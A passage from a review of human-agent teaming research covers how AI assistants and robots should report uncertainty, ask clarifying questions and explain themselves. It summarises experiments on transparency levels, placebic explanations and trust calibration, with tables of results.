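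So advice probably helps more when people must do a lot of planning to get from the information to an action. But these three studies also differ in speed, feedback and participants, and no experiment has varied only the amount of planning.

### Asking the person

An agent can also try to remove its doubt by asking the person, but this works only if the person knows the answer. The searcher at the door can't tell the robot whether a building is safe. The person in the block puzzle knows whether they want the clockwise or the counter-clockwise spiral, but the models tested on that puzzle seldom asked.

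Even a useful question can have side effects. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to evaluate an AI assistant's plans for everyday tasks such as choosing earbuds or buying a car. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and followed the answers. For the others, it answered immediately, and the software chose at random among the same options.

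Each person saw three responses, two of which each broke one of the stated requirements. For example, someone who wanted a smart lock within a week might say they preferred to install it themselves. The assistant would then recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Responses with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
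| Difference | 22 points | 24 points |
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 s | 55 s |

After answering the assistant's questions, people accepted more responses, both right and wrong, and were about as good as before at telling the two apart. Most of the additional wrong responses they accepted had errors in topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of responses with an error in one of those topics, compared with 43% of responses with an error elsewhere.

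Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel that the topic is settled, or they may look less closely at text that visibly follows their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the questions and the tailored answers always appeared together.

Some of the increase was also legitimate, because without questions people often got an option they didn't want. They asked for a change because of preference in 19% of cases without questions and 11% with them. They correctly named the error in 38% of the faulty responses without questions and 30% with them, but this difference wasn't significant. The study therefore shows that questions made people more willing to accept a faulty plan, but it doesn't clearly show that questions made them worse at finding the fault.

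Whether this does harm overall depends on how often the assistant is right. If a good decision means accepting a correct response or asking for a change to a faulty one, people without questions would decide well 61% of the time at any level of accuracy, because they accepted 61% of the correct responses and challenged 61% of the faulty ones. With questions, the rate would be about 57% in this study, where only a third of responses were correct, but 70% if the assistant were right 80% of the time. These estimates depend on the acceptance rates staying the same, and they treat a change requested out of taste as a mistake. They also leave out any improvement in the answers, which is the main reason for asking questions.

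People could catch the errors by comparing the plan with the written requirements. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified an error of this kind, but only one noticed a factual error that contradicted the sources. A question about preferences would not help people catch factual errors.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking a question takes time, so an agent needs a way to decide whether to ask. The robot in *POMDPS and Mixed Reality for Resolving References to Objects* uses a person's speech, gestures and gaze to infer which item they want. It then either asks a question or chooses an item immediately, weighing the accuracy it would gain by asking against the time it would lose.

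Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, built a household agent that treats sending a message as one possible action among many. A language model lists the agent's assumptions, such as "the cupcake is in the living room", and arranges them in a tree. Each branch ends in an action, which gets the score

U = L × G − λC,

where L is the estimated probability that the branch's assumptions are true, G is how much the action would help if they were, C is its cost, and λ sets how much costs count. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

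For example, with λ = 1, walking to the living room might score 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.10, while asking a partner who probably knows where the cupcake is might score 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.20, so the agent would ask. If the chance that the partner knows fell from 0.6 to 0.3, asking would score 0.05 and the agent would walk.

The score is a rough guide, because a language model guesses both L and G. It also gives an action no credit if the action's assumptions are false, even though an agent that finds a room empty learns where not to look. It penalizes a message by its length, regardless of whether the person it interrupts is busy.

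Twelve people did household tasks with three versions of the agent. The tasks took an average of 72.4 steps when the agent communicated selectively, 75.7 when it never communicated and 114.3 when it had to communicate before every physical action. Constant communication was slower partly because each message used up time by design. The difference between selective communication and silence was small, and Seo and colleagues report no significance test for it. The difference was also small in separate tests where two software agents worked together, with the selective version taking 42.8 steps and a version that never sent messages taking 45.4.

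People did rate the selective agent's actions as significantly better suited to their intentions than the silent agent's, and some said they couldn't tell what the silent agent was doing. So the study is good evidence against constant messages, but weak evidence that a few well-chosen ones speed up the task.

### Who knows the costs, and who has the missing fact?

The best choice depends largely on what each side knows.

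| Situation | Better choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the evidence, but the person knows the costs | State the probability | A road manager who knows which hills are dangerous |
| The agent has the evidence, and everyone faces the same known costs | State the probability and give a rule | Searchers who all lose the same time to an injury |
| The agent has the evidence and knows the costs, but acting takes complex planning | Recommend an action and show the probabilities | A route through a minefield |
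| The person has the missing fact | Ask, if the answer could change the action | Which of two spiral pieces the person wants |
| The agent has to act, but only the person knows the costs | Ask about the costs | Whether a late delivery is worse than an expensive one |
| Neither has the missing fact | Recommend a precaution or another measurement | A building that the robot's microphone can't hear into |

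The road-salting experiments are the main reason to include a probability even when the agent could calculate the best action. Advice alone should be enough for someone who always follows it, but people who can't see the reason for a precaution may stop taking it after a few false alarms. Advice alone is easier to defend when there is no time to consider a number, or when the person can't use one.

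After a question, the agent should also say what the answer has not settled. In the smart-lock example, it could say that it has matched the lock to the person's preference but has not confirmed the delivery date. Zheng and colleagues recommend such cues but haven't tested them, and they warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make people check it even less.

An agent could also change its approach from one decision to the next. Luebbers (2024), in *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, suggests that robots encourage people to accept guidance without much effort when the robot is confident, and to think harder when it is not. This would save effort, but it relies on the robot being less confident when it is wrong. A robot that confidently mistook one spiral for another would encourage the person to accept its advice when they should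 question it.

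## How much detail people can use under time pressure and workload

Someone who is driving, watching for threats or answering messages may not have time to read both a probability and the reasons behind it. Reading takes seconds, even when the recommendation is right and the person would have followed it anyway, and they may miss something in another task while they read. An explanation can also raise a doubt they can't resolve, making them hesitate or reject good advice.

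Two earlier studies hint at such drawbacks. In Wang, Zhang and Lim's wine experiment, showing the uncertainty of each measurement slowed people down without improving their decisions. In the 2016 robot study, the incomplete entries came only from groups that received explanations.

### The price of an extra sentence

In the town search, the main costs are in seconds, so reading time can go straight into the calculation. Suppose an extra sentence takes r seconds to read. It improves the person's choice for a share b of the robot's reports, saving s seconds each time, and spoils it for a share d, losing l seconds each time. The average gain per report is

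b × s − d × l − r.

For example, a sentence that saves 60 seconds at one building in ten and never misleads anyone saves an average of six seconds per building, before counting reading time. It is worth including if it takes four seconds to read, but it slows the team down if it takes eight.

The sentence that takes eight seconds to read could still save time overall if the robot attached it only to the least certain fifth of its reports. Reading it would then take an average of 1.6 seconds per building, and the net gain would be 4.4 seconds if those reports included every case in which the sentence helps. But the robot's uncertainty estimates would have to identify those cases, and real systems can do that only partly.

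The formula counts each second of reading as one second lost. The loss could be far greater for someone guarding a vehicle, because an attack may begin while they are reading, and there is no loss for someone who has to wait for the robot anyway.

### Doubts about an application that is working

Context-aware applications act on what they sense about a user's situation, such as location or nearby sounds. In an early controlled study of two such applications, explaining how an application worked helped when it was very certain. When an application behaved appropriately but displayed low certainty, the explanations worsened people's impression of it.

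This is the clearest early evidence that reporting uncertainty can backfire, but a worse impression of the application isn't necessarily mistaken. When a calibrated application reports 60% certainty, it will usually act correctly, so the warning will often seem needless. But it will also be wrong about 40% of the time, which may be a good reason to think less of it. Reporting uncertainty does harm if it leads people to stop using an application that, even with its errors, was better than no help.

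### The agent transparency model

Much of the research on detail and workload comes from military simulations in which one person supervises several robots. Many of these experiments use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three lines of research based on it.

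Situation awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. The model applies these to the agent itself and has three levels of information to support them. The examples here are invented.

| Level | What the agent shows | Example from a robot that plans routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plan | "I am taking the convoy along the north road." |
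| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "There is dense fog on the main road." |
| 3 | Its predictions, their chance of success and any uncertainty | "We should arrive in 20 minutes, but the bridge may be closed." |

The original model puts uncertainty in the third level, together with predictions. An experiment that adds the whole level at once can't show which of the two caused any effect, so some later experiments add uncertainty as a separate step.

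The model lists things an agent could disclose, but it doesn't show how much of the list a busy person can use or which item would change their decision.

### Supervising several vehicles

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had people direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each person completed 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of detail. The first level showed only basic information about the plans, the second added reasons, and the third added both predictions and uncertainty.

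The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. An agent without such information can't lower its confidence to account for it. But it can show what its plan assumes, and an operator who has read the intelligence report may then notice that the report contradicts an assumption.

People performed better as the level of detail rose. With the most detail, they were best at following the agent when it was right and rejecting its advice when it was wrong. Their workload and response time did not increase. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which people performed better but had a higher workload and responded more slowly.

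Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, also studied an agent that helps people defend a base with a team of unmanned vehicles. In their version of the experiment, which the 2018 review summarizes, they separated uncertainty from predictions. The agent presented its plans with reasons, with reasons and predictions, or with reasons, predictions and uncertainty. People again performed best with the most detail, and their workload didn't rise, but this time they took significantly longer to respond as the detail increased.

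The two experiments also presented the information differently. Mercado and colleagues used text, a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map, while Stowers and colleagues put most of it in a separate area below the map, as text and a sliding bar. The slower responses may have come from looking back and forth between the map and this area, or from reading more text. Neither experiment included a comparison that separates the two explanations.

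A third experiment tested uncertainty information with a robot that carries a squad's supplies. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display. Each person used four versions of the display, the last of which marked uncertainty with auras around some icons. Adding predictions to the display helped people understand the robot's reasoning and anticipate what it would do, but adding uncertainty information brought no further benefit.

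| Experiment | What the final step added | Effect of that step | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base defence, 2016 | Predictions and uncertainty together | Better performance | No increase in response time or workload |
| Base defence, later version | Uncertainty alone | Better performance | Slower responses as detail increased, no increase in workload |
| Supply robot | Uncertainty alone | No better understanding of the robot | No difference in workload |

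The last two rows may differ because uncertainty information helps people by changing their decisions. In the base-defence task, people chose between plans, so doubt about one plan could be a reason to choose the other. The supply robot chose its own actions, and the researchers measured whether people understood it. An aura around an icon gave people more to look at, but they had no decision to use it for.

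That is an interpretation after the fact, and the tasks differed in many other ways. The published summary of the later base-defence experiment also reports only the direction of its results, so it isn't clear how many decisions the extra time improved.

Trust and ease of use followed no consistent pattern either. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that operators' trust did not increase further when the interface showed uncertainty. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, people found the system more usable as detail increased. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of another interface based on the model, found that usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, even though operators performed better. A designer relying only on those usability ratings might have removed information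 that helped operators.

The 2018 review describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people identified targets with the help of an automatic classifier. When people were given information about the sensors' accuracy and uncertainty, they identified more targets correctly, but they took longer to decide and had a higher workload. Whether the improvement is worth the extra time and workload depends on the deadline. An operator can take five more seconds if the target will stay in view for a minute, but not if it will disappear in three seconds.

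### When one more detail made things worse

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe the effects of extra detail much more fully in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. In their first experiment, 60 people each guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through three missions of about half an hour. An agent called RoboLeader suggested six route changes per mission, two of which were wrong. Participants also had to find hostile targets on several camera feeds and answer questions from their command. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds.

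Some messages from command contained news about the route, and in each mission two of them gave participants reason to overrule RoboLeader. Participants could therefore catch its errors if they read those messages and connected each one with the relevant suggestion.

One group of 20 got only the suggestion. The second group also got a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third got the same reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour. The percentages and reliance discrimination in the table are calculated from the published averages.

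| | Suggestion only | With a reason | With a reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 (54%) | 1.14 (19%) | 2.65 (44%) |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 (7%) | 1.10 (9%) | 0.75 (6%) |
| Reliance discrimination | +39 points | +72 points | +50 points |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Average decision time | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |
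| People who accepted no wrong suggestions (of 20) | 2 | 9 | 6 |

A few words of explanation cut acceptance of wrong suggestions by almost two-thirds without significantly changing decision time. The explanation probably helped because people could see which news from command to compare with the suggestion. If RoboLeader gave fog as its reason and command had just reported that the road was clear, the conflict was easy to see. Someone who saw only the suggestion had to work out which event it was about.

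Adding the age of the information undid much of this benefit. People accepted significantly more wrong suggestions than with the reason alone (p = .016). Across all 18 decisions, the rise from 14.10 to 15.70 correct with the reason alone just missed significance (p = .053), and the fall to 14.70 when the age was added was not significant.

An old report is more likely to be out of date, but a person who reads that a report of fog is four hours old still has to know how long fog usually lasts there to judge whether the report still holds. The 2018 review calls the age of a report ambiguous and potentially difficult to interpret. Like the two-sensor message of 2016, it was precise but left people unsure what to do with it.

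#### Was it overload?

Wright and colleagues suggest that the additional detail began to overwhelm participants, but their measurements give this little support. Overall workload didn't differ significantly among the groups, and neither did pupil size or eye movements, which the researchers recorded as further signs of mental effort. The group that saw the age of the information reported less time pressure than the group that saw only the reason (46 against 62) and less frustration (34 against 49), although neither difference met the strict threshold the researchers had set for separate workload ratings. That group also did significantly better on questions about objects and people in its surroundings.

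Overloaded people would probably have reported more pressure and noticed less around them. Perhaps the age made the message look more complete, so people felt less need to compare it with the news from command. People who saw both the reason and the age reported more trust in RoboLeader than those who saw only the reason (61.6 against 54.4 out of 84).

Seeing the age didn't confuse everyone. Twelve people in the experiment made all 18 decisions correctly, and six of them were in the group that saw it. The same group also included people who accepted most of the wrong suggestions, so the average doesn't show how widely its members varied.

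The design also made the extra detail easier to take in than it would be on a real mission. People had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they had accepted or rejected it, so they could read the message without missing a target. The experiment therefore shows that a badly chosen detail can do harm even when people have time to read it, but it gives little evidence of how much reading a useful detail would interfere with the task while the convoy kept moving.

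#### With more information about the routes

In the second experiment, participants could see possible events on both the current route and the suggested one. RoboLeader's reasons now had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions, perhaps because the map already gave them much of what they needed to judge a route. Wright and colleagues again found signs that the age of the information lowered performance, but this time people also decided faster. People struggling to interpret a message would probably take longer, so the faster decisions also fit the idea that participants had stopped examining the suggestions closely.

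### Fuller explanations for uncertain diagnoses

More detail may be worth the time it takes to read when the agent is very unsure, because people then have the most to gain by departing from its first choice. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) tested two levels of detail in explanations during a time-critical task. Participants diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with the help of an AI agent called Daphne. In one session, Daphne gave basic explanations that described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words. In the other, it gave likelihoods as numbers, with detailed justifications. Both sessions included cases with high and low uncertainty.

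People did significantly worse on the uncertain cases, but not necessarily because they learned about the uncertainty. A fault with several plausible causes is harder to diagnose whatever the agent reports. The fuller explanations were particularly effective at improving performance on those cases.

An invented example suggests why. If one fault has a likelihood of 95% and every other fault is below 3%, labelling the first one "likely" is enough. If two faults have likelihoods of 45% and 40%, a verbal scale may describe both as "likely", and even the numbers give little reason to prefer one. If a justification added that only the first fault would raise the cabin pressure, the crew could check the pressure gauge to settle the question.

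The detail improves the choice in a larger share of cases (b in the earlier formula) when the diagnosis is uncertain. Reading time stays about the same, so a paragraph that is worth reading for an uncertain fault can waste time for an obvious one.

However, Dutta and colleagues changed two things at once. The fuller version had both numbers and justifications, so either might have produced the benefit. The experiment shows that more explanation was better than less on difficult cases, but because everyone received some explanation, it can't show whether the basic explanations were better than a bare diagnosis.

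Research on industrial plants gives another reason not to assume that more transparency always helps. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on making automation's activity visible to plant operators. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and transparency improved performance. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own dedicated displays, and the benefit did not reappear. These experiments concerned the automation's activity, not its uncertainty. Still, robots and AI assistants are more like the automation in the third experiment, because they carry out sequences of actions rather than control individual components.

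### Adjusting the amount to the person

If the right amount of detail depends on what a person can take in, designers might give more to people who process information quickly. Zhou (2023) tested this idea in a simulated search-and-rescue task for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation on different gaming expertise levels*. Earlier research had found that expert video gamers tend to have better attention and cognitive ability, so they might cope with longer explanations.

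Zhou divided 42 participants into three levels of gaming expertise, based on their reported gaming habits and score in a practice task. The participants worked with agents that gave less detailed or more detailed explanations. Zhou found no evidence that matching the amount of information to expertise improved the experience of using the agent. Participants who reported a higher workload were less satisfied with the explanations.

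The study averaged only 14 people per level, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also varied the amount of information in general, not how much the agent disclosed about its uncertainty. Gaming experience may also be the wrong thing to adapt to, since reading a long message quickly doesn't help much if the message is irrelevant to the next decision.

The second convoy experiment points to a different trait, which is how readily people become complacent about automation. Before the missions, participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitude to automation, meant to measure this trait. Without reasons from RoboLeader, high and low scorers were about equally likely to accept wrong suggestions. When RoboLeader gave reasons, with or without the age of the information, the low scorers did better than the high scorers. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency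 and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, this was mostly because the reasons seemed to hurt the high scorers rather than help anyone else.

This makes it harder to let people choose their own level of detail. An agent could show a short reason first and keep the rest behind a button, so that busy people have less to read. But someone who tends to accept the agent's suggestions would probably rarely press the button. When a suggestion is doubtful and a mistake would be serious, it would be safer for the agent to show, unprompted, the one detail that could change the decision.

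## Why trust and felt understanding can rise without better decisions

In Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment, people who saw both RoboLeader's reasons and the age of its information reported more trust in it than people who saw only its reasons, but they also accepted more than twice as many of its wrong suggestions. A researcher who relied only on the questionnaires would have chosen the display that led to worse decisions.

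### Knowing why an aid makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which university students used an automated aid to help them decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they knew why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

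A general explanation of why an aid makes errors can make people more forgiving of its mistakes without helping them spot new ones. For example, being told that the aid makes more errors in poor light is useful to people who can see that a slide is dark and can judge dark slides better than the aid. Other people just find the errors more forgivable and rely on the aid more, which does harm if the aid is right less often than they would be alone.

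Trust and reliance rose together in these studies, but they don't always. Lee and See (2004) write in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. A trust rating can mislead because people may not act on their trust, and acting on it may be a mistake.

### Explanations without content

People sometimes respond to the form of an explanation more than to its content. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why the person should go first.

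Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. "Placebic" explanations look like reasons but contain no useful information. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although she disliked salad and preferred to avoid it if that didn't affect the result too much.

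Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as a request for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real ones that described the calculation and gave the system's certainty. The table shows median ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and how many people chose the salad.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
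| "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| I understood how the algorithm processed the data | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

People with placebic explanations felt that they understood the algorithm about as well as people with real ones, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. (The rating of 1 in the first column is no surprise, since that group had no explanations to rate.)

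The study is too small to settle much. Eiband and colleagues report no significance tests, and a standard test of four people against none gives p = .09. The placebic version also gave people some reason to choose the salad, because it told them they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal, even if the justification attached to that claim was worthless.

The salad was neither a right nor a wrong choice, so the study measured compliance rather than the quality of decisions. The reasons people gave are more informative than the number who complied. Among those given real explanations, the four who chose the salad cited the system's high certainty. Five others also noticed the certainty but thought the salad wasn't enough of an improvement to override the mother's wishes. These five used the information well, weighing it against what was at stake.

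The placebo effect doesn't always appear. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether Eurovision Song Contest songs were winners or losers. People who saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI had reached its answer, were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare explanations with a placebic explanation as well as with no explanation. Ooge, Kato and Verbert give similar advice after finding that explanations raised adolescents' initial trust in an e-learning system. For an explanation of uncertainty, the placebo could be a sentence such as "I have calculated how sure I am", or real confidence figures shuffled among the reports. If people do just as well with shuffled figures, the benefit doesn't come from knowing which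 reports are doubtful.

### Forks and pins

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that almost any coherent explanation will satisfy users more than none, whatever its quality. They therefore want researchers to test separately whether an explanation is "actionable", meaning that it gives people relevant information they can use to choose what to do. An actionable explanation is close to a decision-facilitating one, though their experiment was about learning from an agent rather than deciding when to doubt it.

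In an online study, 108 people practised chess puzzles involving forks (attacking two pieces at once) and pins (trapping a piece in front of a more valuable one). After a wrong move in practice, an agent recommended the best one. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third group got the recommendation with an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then did up to five test puzzles without the agent's guidance.

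Each attempt at a puzzle received the score

1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds),

so a puzzle solved in the minimum of two moves scored 0.129 if it took 30 seconds and 0.102 if it took 48.

| | Recommendation only | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

During practice, the group given placebic explanations did significantly better than the group given only recommendations. In the test, it did significantly worse than the group given actionable explanations. If the study had ended after practice, the placebic explanation "This move is the most advantageous" might have seemed like a good one.

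Ratings did not differ significantly for satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the agent or the perceived power of its explanations. So people who received the more useful explanation didn't rate it significantly higher.

These results support only part of the argument. Shymanski and colleagues claim in the abstract to have demonstrated that most explanations raise satisfaction, but neither kind of explanation did so here. They acknowledge this in the discussion for the placebic kind. They suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred each time one appeared. The actionable group's advantage over people who got only recommendations was not significant.

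The scores should also be read with caution. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 44% of the test attempts because they were unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. The share was almost the same in all three groups, which is reassuring. But the analysis appears to treat each puzzle as a separate observation, even though one person could contribute five, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are.

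### Why the vague robot message gained no trust

People trusted the faulty robot almost exactly as much with the 2016 two-sensor message as with no explanation, but they said they understood the robot better, at least in the first round of data. So people can feel better informed without making better decisions or trusting the agent more.

One plausible reason is that the robot's teammates saw the consequences of every decision. If they followed a wrong "safe" report, they died in the simulation and the team had to start again, so they could tell the report was wrong even when it described the sensor readings. The users of the nutrition app never found out whether the diet worked. The chess players saw whether each move was right, and their ratings didn't rise with explanations either.

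Feedback can't be the whole answer, though, because the students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study had also watched their aid make errors, and an explanation still restored their trust. The difference may lie in what the explanations covered. The students learned why the aid might fail, whereas the two-sensor message reported a clear camera picture without mentioning that the camera was faulty, so it gave people no reason to excuse the robot's mistakes.

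An experiment could separate these possibilities by showing half the participants the outcome after each building and the other half only at the end. If visible consequences kept trust down in 2016, the two-sensor message should raise trust only in the second group. Giving some participants in each half an extra sentence about the camera's weakness would show whether an excuse also matters.

### Credit for one's own choices

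Feedback can also distort ratings, because people may judge an agent by their own performance. Gurney and colleagues tested this with data from the 2016 robot experiment and the later experiment with a robot that learned. They compared people who worked with the same version of the robot and followed it equally often, but made different numbers of correct decisions.

People who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, even though it behaved the same way towards everyone. They agreed more with statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare." Each additional correct decision was associated with a benevolence rating 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale in the first experiment (199 people) and 0.10 points higher in the second (159 people).

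The results for other traits were mixed. Ratings of the robot's integrity rose with correct decisions in the first experiment but not the second. Ratings of its ability were weakly related to correct decisions in the second experiment, but too few people answered those questions in the first experiment to tell whether the two were related.

Gurney and colleagues suggest that people's mood after doing well or badly may affect their ratings, or that people are more comfortable blaming the robot than themselves. Opinions of the robot could also have affected performance, since people who thought well of it may have read its messages more carefully and so made better decisions. The analysis can't rule this out, because nobody assigned people to succeed or fail.

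If good results raise ratings, some of the trust in the better messages tested in 2016 may have come from success. With the faulty robot, the confidence group's rate of correct decisions was 20 percentage points higher than the recommendation-only group's. If success had affected ratings of ability as strongly as it affected ratings of benevolence, that gap would account for about 0.6 points of the 1.84-point difference in trust, or roughly a third. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that success didn't produce the whole gain.

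### When an unreliable agent deserves trust

People gave a robot with a broken camera more than 6 out of 7 for ability. This high rating is defensible because the robot also helped them avoid its mistakes, and a person can reasonably depend on an agent that does this.

Suppose agent A is right about 80 of 100 cases and marks 25 as doubtful, including 15 of its 20 errors. Agent B is right about 90 but marks none. Someone who can correctly resolve every marked case, for example by taking a closer look, makes 95 good decisions with A and 90 with B, and so has good reason to prefer A even though it is less accurate.

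Someone who can only guess at the doubtful cases, and gets half of them right, makes about 82 good decisions with A. This person would do better with B. So whether A deserves more trust depends partly on what the person can do after a warning.

Researchers can distinguish this kind of trust from misplaced trust by testing whether it depends on the quality of the agent and its warnings. If they shuffle agent A's warnings so they no longer coincide with its errors, trust should drop once people have seen some outcomes. Trust that stays high probably came from reassurance. Researchers can also give the same explanation with a good agent and a bad one, since deserved trust should differ between them. Dzindolet and colleagues' explanation seems to fail this second test.

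It also helps to ask people about individual reports. Someone who rates the robot 6 out of 7 overall but thinks its mistaken report is probably wrong trusts it sensibly, yet someone who believed every report could give the same overall rating.

### How trust changes with experience

People who learn the outcomes can check whether an agent's confidence figures are accurate, and the further off the figures are, the sooner they can tell. In the published mission of the military study, the robot gave 63% confidence for each of three reports, and all three were wrong. If the figure had been accurate and the errors independent, that would happen about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), so three reports already gave good reason to suspect the figure.

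Smaller errors take much longer to notice. If an agent is right in a share *a* of cases, the share that a person sees in *n* cases will typically differ from *a* by about

√(a × (1 − a) / n).

If an AI is right 70% of the time, the typical error in estimating its accuracy from observed cases is about 14 percentage points after ten cases and 8 after thirty. Someone would need to see about 84 cases before the gap between that accuracy and a stated confidence of 80% was twice the typical error. Li and colleagues used the same ten-point gap, so it isn't surprising that few people noticed it after ten practice photos without feedback.

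People also don't always get feedback on the advice they reject. The searchers in the 2016 study entered every building, so they learned whether the robot had been right even when they ignored it. A doctor who dismisses an AI's suggested diagnosis and never orders the test that would confirm it doesn't find out whether the suggestion was right. Underreliance could then last longer than overreliance, because people rarely learn that advice they rejected was good.

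#### A robot that declines to help

Trust can recover at different speeds after similar setbacks. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate for about 20 minutes. Halfway through, the robot declined a request for help with a fire. It told half the players only "I'm busy" and told the others that it had to help someone leave the building first. The robot became available again after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

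Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points during the game, and filled in a longer questionnaire before and after it.

| | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end | 6.21 | 7.89 |
| Longer questionnaire, before the game | 70.6 | 72.2 |
| Longer questionnaire, after the game | 64.2 | 66.4 |

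Hearing the reason for the refusal barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but by the end, players who had heard it trusted the robot significantly more than those who had not (p = .026). Measuring trust only once, just after the refusal, would have missed this benefit.

The longer questionnaire gives little evidence that the reason made a difference, because the declines were almost equal, at 6.4 points without the reason and 5.8 with it. Webb and colleagues still count it as further support, because the decline was significant without the reason (p = .047) and not with it (p = .090).

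The robot explained its priorities rather than its uncertainty, and "I'm busy" is already a short explanation. Players needed the robot for some fires, so the study doesn't show whether more trust would have led them to call on it more. The robot's reason was true, and it did come back to help. But players never learned that the person in need existed, so a false excuse might have worked just as well.

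### Feeling informed and being informed

The military students who saw confidence figures felt they understood the robot better, but they were worse at naming its broken parts. They had learned when to doubt the robot, which was enough to decide about the gear, but not why it failed. A test of understanding therefore has to match how the person will use the knowledge.

Explanations can leave people knowing less than they would have learned alone, even when they answer people's questions. In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people half an hour to work out how to run a simplified nuclear power plant. Forty-four could ask a computer or a humanoid robot what it would do and why, while the other eleven had no help. The agent's answers gave a relevant reading, such as that the water in the steam generator was too low.

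The self-taught group scored significantly higher on the final test than three of the four groups with an agent, although the researchers had expected the people with help to learn more. The self-taught group also damaged the plant more often during practice, and may have learned from those failures.

They also got more practice, because they didn't stop to ask questions and so took more actions in the half hour. Every group that got suggestions could also hear the reasons for them, so the study can't show whether the advice or the explanations interfered with learning. The result is more a warning about using an agent as a tutor than about explanations as such.

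### What to measure together

A trust rating is much more useful when it is reported with how often people accepted right advice, how often they accepted wrong advice, and the outcome of the task. The table shows some patterns that might appear when a study adds an explanation.

| Trust | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Task outcome | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | More | Less | Better | People rely on the agent in better-chosen cases |
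| Higher | More | More | Better or worse, depending on the agent's accuracy | The explanation persuades people |
| Higher | Same | Same | Same | The explanation reassures people |
| Lower | About the same | Less | Better | The explanation helps but makes the agent less appealing |

The first-person hedges that Kim and colleagues tested improved accuracy but made people less willing to use the system again, which is close to the last pattern.

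Success may affect people's trust ratings, so researchers could ask for a rating after each recommendation, before the outcome is known, and again afterwards. The change between the two would show how much the rating depends on the outcome.

Testing people's understanding can help show why an explanation failed. If people can't say which reports are likely to be wrong, they need a clearer or more informative explanation. If they can but still follow those reports, rewording the explanation is unlikely to help.
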